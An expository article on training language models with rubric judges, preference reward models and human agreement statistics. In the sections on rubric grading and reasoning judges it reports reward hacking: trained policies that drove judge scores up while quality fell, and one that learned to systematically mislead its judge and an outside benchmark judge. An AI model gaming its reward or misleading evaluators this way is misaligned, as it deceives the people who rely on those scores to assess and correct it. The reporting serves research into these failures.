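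The panel is too expensive to use throughout most training runs, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, although the training reward kept rising.

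### When the rubric rewards a worse answer

A better judge did not prevent the second failure. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with those of the model before training. When the three panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

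| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those about errors and omissions carried only 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't foresee every way it might mislead. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and met more of the content criteria, but slightly fewer of those about errors and omissions. The share of safety-warning criteria they met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet their safety rating fell a little.

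This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on errors, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The judges without a rubric also had written instructions to rate five qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between two written standards, and no physician decided between them. Still, most users would probably side with the judges without a rubric if an answer had become almost three times as long and less accurate.

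A stronger training judge reduced the drop in the overall rating from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science.

On HealthBench's questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on errors and omissions. One criterion penalizes an answer that lists a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. But the policy had not trained on these rubrics, so the smaller drop doesn't show that such criteria would have prevented the problem. According to LLM Reference, scores on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 variant for clinical work, are adjusted for length. This removes length as an easy way to gain points, but it doesn't address short answers that are wrong.

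### Simple rubrics and elaborate ones

If rubrics help, more detailed ones might help more. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for rubric grading, recommends scoring every criterion separately. This prevents a good impression on one criterion from influencing the others and lets developers find out which criteria are unreliable.

The RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advice by comparing five grading methods on four sets of answers that experts had already scored. In the simplest method, one prompt contains the whole rubric and the model returns a score. In criteria decomposition, a model breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program then tunes their weights on artificial examples. The list-of-items method makes a separate request for each item. The other two methods rewrite the prompt automatically.

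The table shows some of the average errors as a percentage of the scoring scale:

| Answers and grader | Single rubric | More elaborate method |
|---|---|---|
| School essays, GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% (decomposition) |
| Replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% (decomposition) |
| Biology questions, GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% (list of items) |
| Biology questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% (list of items) |

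Decomposition did worse than the single rubric in all ten comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Separate requests helped the three smaller models on the biology questions and hurt the two larger ones, but with only 48 questions, most of those differences could be due to chance. One of the automatic rewriting methods was far worse on the harmful requests, with an error of 43.6% for GPT-4.1.

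According to RAND's summary, the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Those graders also used single rubrics but were weaker models, so the reduction measures the benefit of a better model. The evidence for simpler grading comes from the comparisons within one model.

The study included no medical advice and no reasoning models, and its grader models are old. The experts also scored the essays as a whole, which may favor a grader that does the same. But other results are consistent with its findings. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a single rating based on the whole rubric worked better than a weighted sum. Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading each medical criterion in isolation changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

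These findings are compatible with the large gains from rubrics in training. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues wrote from reference answers gave the judge information it might have lacked, such as the right starting dose. RAND's decomposition split the rubric more finely without adding information. Rubrics seem to help mainly through the information they contain.

### What the author of a rubric decides

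The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting quality into criteria makes it possible to check answers that have no verifiable reward. Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a special case, a rubric with a single criterion that a program can test. Narrow questions also seem to make people more consistent. Google Research found that raters of health answers agreed significantly more when they answered yes-or-no questions than when they used Likert scales. A version with only the relevant questions also cut rating time by more than half.

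Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply the idea most strictly, to questions about images. They decide whether each criterion can be verified, rather than classifying the whole task. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a model extracts that value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares it with the correct value. A model judge handles only the remaining criteria. The extractor may not return a judgement such as "the description is correct", because the program would then be checking another model's opinion. On three sets of training data, the method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with ordinary RLVR.

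In the fever example, a program could check a dose in this way, and a model could reliably detect a recommendation of aspirin, but neither could determine that an answer should lose 6 points for recommending it. The objection to rubrics is that they move the subjective part of the judgement into the choice of criteria, their weights and the rule for combining them.

Defensible rules for combining the same grades can rank some answers differently. In HealthBench, strengths can make up for failures, so answer A could recommend aspirin and still win. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, so A would lose if avoiding aspirin were essential. *ClinConsensus* gives each case 30 criteria and awards no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10.

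Other scoring choices affect only the published number. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers with the original formula and then with credit for every error avoided. The untrained model got 0.212 by the first method and 0.474 by the second. For any one question, the second score is the first one shifted and rescaled, so the advantages in training would be identical.

The choice of criteria probably matters most. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the medical rubrics, the panel scored its answers at 0.75. Without the rubrics the score was 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised it above 0.38. Some of the difference arises because the rubrics contain facts the model didn't know. But the model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, and often didn't because it couldn't tell which points the rubric's author had chosen. Two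 physicians writing rubrics for the same question might well choose different points.

These choices are at least written down, as they are in a test suite, but that helps less when a model writes a new rubric for every question. Gunjal and colleagues print two sample rubrics that word their pitfalls in opposite ways. An answer meets the medical pitfall criterion if it "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection, which is bad, but meets the science one if it avoids a mistaken assumption, which is good. If the judge takes the wording literally, a formula that treats both alike will score one of them backwards, which may be one reason why removing the pitfalls made no difference. The problem is easy to spot when the two rubrics are side by side, but checking 20,000 of them would take a lot of expert time.

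## Creative writing and other answers judged by preference

Two very different short stories about a lighthouse keeper can both be good, and readers who prefer different ones need not be mistaken. Developers therefore score creative writing by preference. A reader, or a model that imitates readers, rates each text or chooses between two.

### Rating one text or comparing two

Rating eight stories takes eight judgements, whereas comparing every story with every other takes 28. But a judge that sees each story on its own may call almost everything good. Comparing stories doesn't require a stable scale, but a story's result depends on which others it is compared with.

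Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, ran into both problems when they trained a model to search the web and write long research reports. In early experiments, a judge rated each report alone, marking each rubric criterion as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The total was close to 1 in about half of the cases, so it hardly separated good reports from poor ones. They then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Their model was still weaker at that stage, and almost every report lost.

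Both methods give most reports in a group the same reward, so there is little for the policy to learn from. In the final version, the judge reads the two reports together but rates each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A program combines the ratings into a total between 0 and 1 for each report and calculates:

score = total of the new report / (total of the new report + total of the reference report)

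Suppose the reference report gets 0.80. A new report that gets 0.72 has a relative score of 0.47, and one that gets 0.60 has a relative score of 0.43. Both would have lost under the win-or-lose rule. Xie and colleagues convert the relative scores into five reward levels, so these two reports get rewards of 0.5 and 0.25. A report that equals or beats the reference gets 1, and one with a relative score below 0.425 gets 0. Tiny differences don't affect the reward unless the scores fall on either side of a boundary between levels.

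### Turning comparisons into a reward

If the policy writes several stories for one prompt, a judge can compare every pair and reward each story with its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four stories, a story that beats all three others earns 1, and a story that beats only one earns 0.33. The average is always 0.5, however good the stories are, so developers need to compare them with an outside text to see whether the policy is improving.

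A more common method is to train a reward model on people's choices, so that it can score a single story. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the scores of two texts, r(A) and r(B), to the probability that a reader prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, that the reader prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the reader's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if the reader chose B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

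The formula places all texts on one scale. If B also leads a third story by one point, A leads that story by two, and readers should prefer A to it 88% of the time. A single scale can't describe readers with opposite tastes. If half of them love a story's dark humor and the other half hate it, the formula's best fit gives the story and its rival equal scores, just as it would for two stories that nobody can tell apart.

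When 60% of readers prefer answer A to answer B, training on every vote should give the two answers scores that differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the dataset stores only the majority's choice, training keeps pushing the scores apart, just as training a classifier on majority labels pushes it toward certainty.

A model can also learn to predict ratings. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a small model called PrefBERT to predict a rating from 1 to 5, given a reference answer, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. One of their prompts asks for a 66-word appeal to save the television series *The Exorcist*:

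| Response | Human rating | ROUGE-L | General reward model | PrefBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 688 words explaining that a work of fiction can't literally be saved | 1 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 58 words in support of the petition | 4 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The general reward model, trained on comparisons, preferred the response that was ten times too long. Li and colleagues then used each score to train a 3-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.59 before training, 3.37 after training with ROUGE-L, 3.98 with PrefBERT and 3.99 with the general reward model. The last figure may be too high, because people found the answers from that last model wordy and model judges tend to favor longer answers.

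### How far readers agree

The answer depends on who the readers are. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American creative-writing programs and several AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Two groups of readers, 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers, then chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The table shows the kappa within each group:

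| Readers | AI excerpts from | Which is closer to the author's style? | Which is better written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | prompted models | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Trained writers | a model trained on the author's books | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| General readers | prompted models | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| General readers | a model trained on the author's books | 0.26 | 0.12 |

If chance agreement is 50%, two readers pick the same excerpt 54% of the time at a kappa of 0.08 and about 84% of the time at a kappa of 0.67.

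The two groups also preferred different texts. When the AI excerpts came from prompted models, the trained writers strongly favored the human excerpts for quality, while the general readers tended to favor the AI ones. A reward based on either group's choices would have pushed a policy away from what the other group liked. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups favored the AI excerpts, choosing them with an estimated probability of 58% for the trained writers and 70% for the general readers. The trained writers had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own, so some of the agreement among them may reflect their shared education.

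*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar divide in five other datasets. It modeled each reader's choices from features of the texts and grouped readers whose choices depended on similar features. One group was mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and experts, even though the grouping used no information about readers' backgrounds.

Readers who disagree with one another can still be fairly consistent in their own taste. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people 100 pairs of short passages each, mostly from fiction and poetry, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The readers agreed only minimally with one another. Yet a small model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and training on only 15 choices gave about 70%. The majority's choices were harder to predict, and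 the best model of them reached 67.7%. What people reported about their reading habits did little to improve predictions.

Agreement can also be high. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed on 91.6% of their judgements about short stories. They agreed more about quality than about genre, tone and style. The 91.6% figure is raw agreement, so it includes agreement by chance. It also depends on how different the stories are. Almost everyone will prefer a coherent story to a muddled one, but personal taste matters more when both are polished.

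How much raters agree also depends on what they are asked to judge. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which experts applied a set of creativity tests to stories. Their average kappa was 0.41, with individual tests ranging from 0.27 to 0.66. In another study, raters assessed the psychological depth of stories and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72.

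People also disagree about ordinary chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They found substantial disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Preferences about length contributed to 38% to 44% of the disagreements, aesthetic taste to 14% to 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% to 24%. One disputed pair consisted of two recipes for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and it is hard to imagine a decisive argument for either one.

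### Predicting what readers prefer

A reward model or judge has to predict these preferences. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this on stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a common prompt and vote for stories they like. They kept pairs in which one story had clearly more votes despite being posted later. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the winner had been longer in 65% of them. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of the pairs. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

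The result was weaker for stories written by AI. Fein and colleagues had GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Readers preferred the model's best pick only 57% of the time and its worst pick 41% of the time, even though the model rated these two stories furthest apart. This test is closer to reinforcement learning, where the reward model must rank a policy's own texts. Reddit votes also reflect its users' tastes and their social reasons for voting.

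*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tried to isolate taste in judging stories and other texts by removing those with obvious errors and pairs of very different length. Trained annotators rated the remaining texts for creativity, and a pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. Four standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance, and 14 language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that reasons before it chooses reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

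There is little evidence for the paper's claim that the reasoning explains the result. Two similar reward models scored only between 50% and 63%, and judges with extended reasoning did no better than other judges. In *LitBench*, written reasoning lowered a trained model's accuracy to 72%. The averages in *Beyond Correctness* also need some caution, because two unrelated reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

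Rating individual stories seems harder still. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 subjective qualities, such as surprise. The highest rank correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on length and detail. According to the survey of narrative methods, models are much better at ranking story-writing systems than individual stories. Ranking systems may be enough for a leaderboard, but a training reward has to distinguish one story from another.

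Reward model scores also fail to reflect disagreement among readers. The Bradley–Terry models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored one answer above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice did not solve this, though in theory it should produce smaller differences in score. The researchers were better able to tell disputed pairs from agreed ones with a reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each answer. A developer could use such a model to leave disputed pairs out of training, or to avoid heavily rewarding one answer over the other.

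### Judges that reason before they score

Judges that reason longer might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a wide range of chat requests. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge in place of people. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its ratings of answers from 0 to 9. The small judges supplied the rewards for training policies, and the gold-standard judge graded those policies on 1,000 new requests. This judge had the same role as the oracle in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

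The non-reasoning judges learned to return a rating directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted rating − gold-standard rating)² / 81

A prediction that is off by three points earns 0.89. A program can verify this reward exactly, but the key is another model's opinion.

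On a fixed set of answers, both kinds of judge agreed well with the gold standard, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 for the largest non-reasoning judge and 0.89 for a reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters. They behaved very differently in training, where every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most of these policies eventually got the top rating of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the starting model prevented it.

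With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned a systematic way of misleading the judge, which it used consistently. The gold-standard judge already had instructions meant to prevent such manipulation, and several attempts to improve those instructions failed.

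The outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. This small model therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). However, it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies built on two other base models did not do as well.

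Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what mattered:

- **No imitation.** Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning agreed slightly less with the gold standard, and policies exploited them much as they had exploited the non-reasoning judges.
- **Rubrics.** Rubrics written by the gold-standard judge raised a non-reasoning judge's agreement from 0.88 to 0.90, but the reward hacking continued.
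- **Shorter reasoning.** A judge that reasoned for 43 tokens on average, instead of 982, led to more reward hacking.
- **Comparisons.** A reasoning judge that compared pairs, with the win rate as the reward, took about six times as long to train with. The resulting policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, again with misleading outputs.

The paper calls the reasoning judges more effective because they led to higher gold-standard scores. But if the gold-standard judge can be made to overrate outputs, its scores no longer measure quality. The small judges may have acquired its weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so that the gold-standard judge also overrated any output they overrated. This would explain why the imitation stage made such a difference.

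The result also shows that checking with a second judge can miss problems. Here the second judge rated the outputs favorably, and people found the problem only by reading them.

### Writing tasks as multiple-choice questions

Some developers turn writing tasks into multiple-choice questions so that they don't have to judge new texts. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 items from existing preference datasets, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The policy sees the prompt and both answers, labelled A and B in random order, and has to reason about which is better. An exact-match rule scores the choice. The researchers removed items that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

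When the policy trained only on these questions, which ask it to choose between texts rather than write one, its responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added some ordinary training with a reward model, using a small set of prompts and a weight of 0.1. The method still uses a reward model but relies on it less.

They compared this mixture with training on the reward model alone. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following:

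| Base model | Reward model alone | Mostly multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The benchmarks use different scales, so the averages are hard to interpret. Almost half of the largest gain comes from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. On a creative-writing benchmark, the same model improved from 69.5 to 75.7, but the non-reasoning model got slightly worse.

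To test whether the gain came simply from the extra preference data, the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Its average rose only from 32.7 to 33.8. This suggests that reasoning about the choice helps, but the multiple-choice version also had some training with the reward model, which could explain part of the difference.

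The new format makes the answer closed, but the question is still subjective. The rule can verify that the policy chose the text labeled as preferred in the dataset, but not that this text is better. If only one person labeled the pair, the answer key reflects that person's taste. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of options can introduce cultural or personal bias. Keeping only pairs that nearly everyone agrees on would make the key easier to defend, but it would also remove the cases where taste matters most.

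With only two options, lucky guesses are also common. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a model judge trained this way can choose the preferred text for bad reasons and still earn the reward. They used 12,000 pairs with written human critiques to train a second model, which lists the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A judge that chooses correctly then earns a bonus in proportion to this score:

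2 × points covered / (2 × points covered + points missed + 2 × points misstated)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Judges trained with the bonus did better on all seven benchmarks, including two of creative writing. With the bonus, a lucky guess scores lower than a well-argued choice, but what counts as well argued still depends on the people who wrote the critiques.

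## How agreement between people limits a score

Developers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. People also differ from one another, so even an ideal judge can't match all of them, and its score is hard to interpret without a human figure beside it. Studies of the different kinds of answer offer such figures, but in different measures:

| Answer | Study | What people judged | Agreement |
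|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | An and colleagues | which of 26 options is right | Fleiss' kappa 0.83 |
| Disputed label | Huynh and colleagues | the main activity in a clip | 67.8% chose the stored option |
| Mathematical answer | *TinyV* | whether a rejected answer was right | same verdict as two models on 199 of 200 |
| Time span | Sigurdsson and colleagues | start and end of an action in Charades | mean IoU 0.73 |
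| Program | Wu and colleagues | whether a patch is correct | all five developers agreed on 62.4% |
| Formal statement | *Beyond Compilation* | whether it is faithful to the text | pairs agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% |
| Short fact | Huang and colleagues | whether an answer matches the reference | kappa 0.93 between a person and GPT-4o |
| Medical advice | Borgohain and Mariathas | whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% raw, kappa about 0.36 |
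| Literary excerpt | Chakrabarty and colleagues | which is better written | kappa 0.41 and 0.67 for trained writers, 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. An IoU of 0.73 measures how much two spans overlap, not how often two people agree. The developers' 62.4% counts only the patches on which all five gave the same verdict, so it understates how often any two of them agreed. When five people split, four or six of their ten pairs still agree. Two randomly chosen developers therefore agreed on between 77% and 85% of the patches, which is about as high as the physicians' 77.5% or higher.

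Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so the physicians' 0.36 and the trained writers' 0.41 don't show that people disagree about medical criteria about as much as they do about prose style. Three of the rows compare people with a model or an answer key rather than with each other. Comparisons are safest within one study, such as the one between the trained writers and the general readers.

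### When there is a right answer

Suppose that a yes/no question has a right answer, that each rater finds it with probability q, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If raters do better than a coin toss, this gives their accuracy:

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

A judge that is always right agrees with a rater only when the rater is right, so its expected agreement rate is also limited to q. The limit is higher when the judge is compared with the majority of three raters, which is right with probability 3q² − 2q³.

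| Two raters agree | Perfect judge matches one rater | Perfect judge matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 81% | 89% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

If raters agree with each other 81% of the time, a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 11% of the time when compared with single raters, even though the raters made all of those errors. Comparing the same judge with the majority vote of five raters would remove most of this effect and give it a score of 99%.

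If a judge is right with probability j and a rater is right with probability q, they agree with probability jq + (1 − j)(1 − q). When j equals q, this is again 81%. A judge that matches raters 85% of the time would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 89% for a rater. So if the question is objective and the errors are independent, a judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with one another is more accurate than a single person.

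### When there is only a preference

Suppose 70% of people prefer story A to story B and nobody is mistaken. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. As with the 60/40 split over an offensive post, a scorer does best by always picking the more popular answer, which matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time.

The scorer that always picks A therefore beats human agreement by 12 percentage points because it picks the more popular story, not because it judges stories better than people do. Adding raters would not raise the 70% limit, because 30% of people would still prefer B. It would make the majority label more predictable, though, so a judge could match that label almost every time and still disagree with 30% of readers.

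The arithmetic is the same in both cases, with the share of people who prefer A replacing the raters' accuracy. An agreement of 81% could therefore mean that raters are right 89% of the time, or that 89% of people share a preference on every question. It could also mean that people are unanimous on 62% of the questions and evenly split on the other 38%, since they would then agree 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 81% of the time. In that case, no judge could match a random person more than 81% of the time, because any answer to an evenly split question matches half of the people. So when people agree 81% of the time, the limit for a judge is between 81% and 89%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions.

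### Judges compared with people

The best-known comparison comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Six chatbots answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 made the same kind of choice. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets, and trained a model to imitate their choices. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 existing datasets, a collection they call JUDGE-BENCH. The table shows some of the results, with GPT-4o as the judge for JUDGE-BENCH:

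| Task | Measure | Model with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first part, without ties | raw agreement | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first part, with ties | raw agreement | 66% | 63% |
| GDPval | raw agreement, half credit for a tie against a win | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| JUDGE-BENCH, recipes | rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| JUDGE-BENCH, QAGS (summaries) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
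| JUDGE-BENCH, DICES (safety of conversations) | kappa | −0.22 | 0.32 |

GPT-4's lead on MT-Bench doesn't show that it judged better than the raters. Zheng and colleagues explain that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Leaving out ties also favored GPT-4. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties, so the 85% covers only the answer pairs on which it was consistent. With ties included, its lead shrank to 3 points on the first part of the questions, and it trailed the raters by 1 point on the second.

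Agreement also depends on which answers are compared. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between two chatbots widened. A judge can therefore score well on a benchmark that mixes strong and weak models and still be unreliable at comparing two versions of the same model.

Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit on GPT-4's score at 90%, the agreement between a rater and the majority of raters. This is almost exactly the agreement expected if each rater's own vote counts toward a majority of two or three. When two raters agree 81% of the time, the expected figure is (1 + 0.81) / 2, or 90.5%, for any kind of question. No judge could exceed this limit on the votes they collected, but to reach it, a judge would have to predict how each small group happened to vote.

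*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports the opposite result on the same benchmark. People agreed with one another 82.7% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with them 67.1% of the time and Qwen 3, the best model judge, 71.9%. But the human figure is close to the earlier one that excluded ties, and the GPT-4 figure is close to the earlier one that included them, so the two may not cover the same votes. The gap between people and Qwen 3 is much smaller in Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, which was 0.478 among people and 0.426 for Qwen 3.

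In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with the professionals 5 percentage points less than they agreed with each other. If one piece of work were always objectively better, the formulas above would make the professionals right 82% of the time and the grader 74%, an 8-point gap in accuracy. This estimate is rough because the measure gives half credit for some ties and the professionals also considered style and appearance. The grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed less with the professionals on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that it favors answers like its own, and they still recommend human grading.

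The human figures for JUDGE-BENCH compare a single rater with the pooled ratings of the group. Bavaresco and colleagues call this an upper bound, but GPT-4o exceeded it on the recipes. Pooling cancels much of the raters' individual noise, so a good judge can be closer to the pooled rating than a typical person is. On most datasets with a human figure, the models stayed well below it. GPT-4o agreed with people on the safety of conversations less often than it would have by chance, which gave it a negative kappa. Refusals can't explain this, because the researchers replaced unusable responses with random ratings, which would pull kappa toward zero.

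### Could a model replace a rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. They leave out one rater at a time and test whether the model or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. This is fairer because neither one's own vote counts toward the standard. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the raters, after an allowance for the model being cheaper. They suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are untrained workers.

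On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but none passed on the tenth, MT-Bench. These results depend heavily on the discount. When it was below 0.05, the four models examined failed on all but one dataset. A pass therefore means that a model is close enough to a human rater for the savings to justify using it, not that it is better than the rater.

The test also rewards conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by their measure, always predicts the majority vote. Suppose again that three people vote A, A and B. If the test leaves out the person who chose B, a judge that says A matches both remaining votes and the person matches neither. If it leaves out someone who chose A, the judge and that person each match one of the two remaining votes. The judge therefore never does worse than the person left out, even on a subjective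 question such as which story is better. For subjective questions, Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that gives minority votes more weight.

Their results include a model that often agreed with people but showed little ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, did as well as or better than a human rater in 87% of comparisons, against roughly 45% for the other models. Yet across all four qualities rated in that dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, the lowest of the six models.

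### Telling error from taste

None of these agreement figures shows whether people disagreed because some were wrong or because they had different standards. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) adds a third possibility, that raters considered several answers reasonable but the form forced them to choose one.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people answer "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, and 40 answer "no". This could happen because 60 are sure that it is toxic and 40 are sure that it isn't, or because all 100 think either answer is defensible and 60 happened to tick "yes". In the second case, nobody disagrees. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from such votes which case applies, even if raters never make careless mistakes. The remedy is to let raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or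 to add a clearly defined option such as "maybe".

This can change which judge a developer should choose. The researchers compared five models on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge by the usual measure of agreement. The dataset doesn't record how many of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried different assumptions. If none would have, Sonnet's decisions about whether to allow a comment matched people's decisions 61% of the time, and Mistral Small's matched only 6% of the time. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% for Sonnet and 84% for Mistral Small.

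Another way to separate error from taste is to give raters more information and see whether they change their minds. When a rater on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters were willing to switch in 34% of these cases, which suggests they had missed something. In 41% they called the explanation reasonable but kept their choice, as you would expect if the disagreement was a matter of taste. They rejected the explanation in the remaining 25%. These shares are only a rough guide, because a fluent explanation can also persuade people to abandon a correct answer. A control group that saw equally fluent arguments for the wrong answer would have shown how often that happens.

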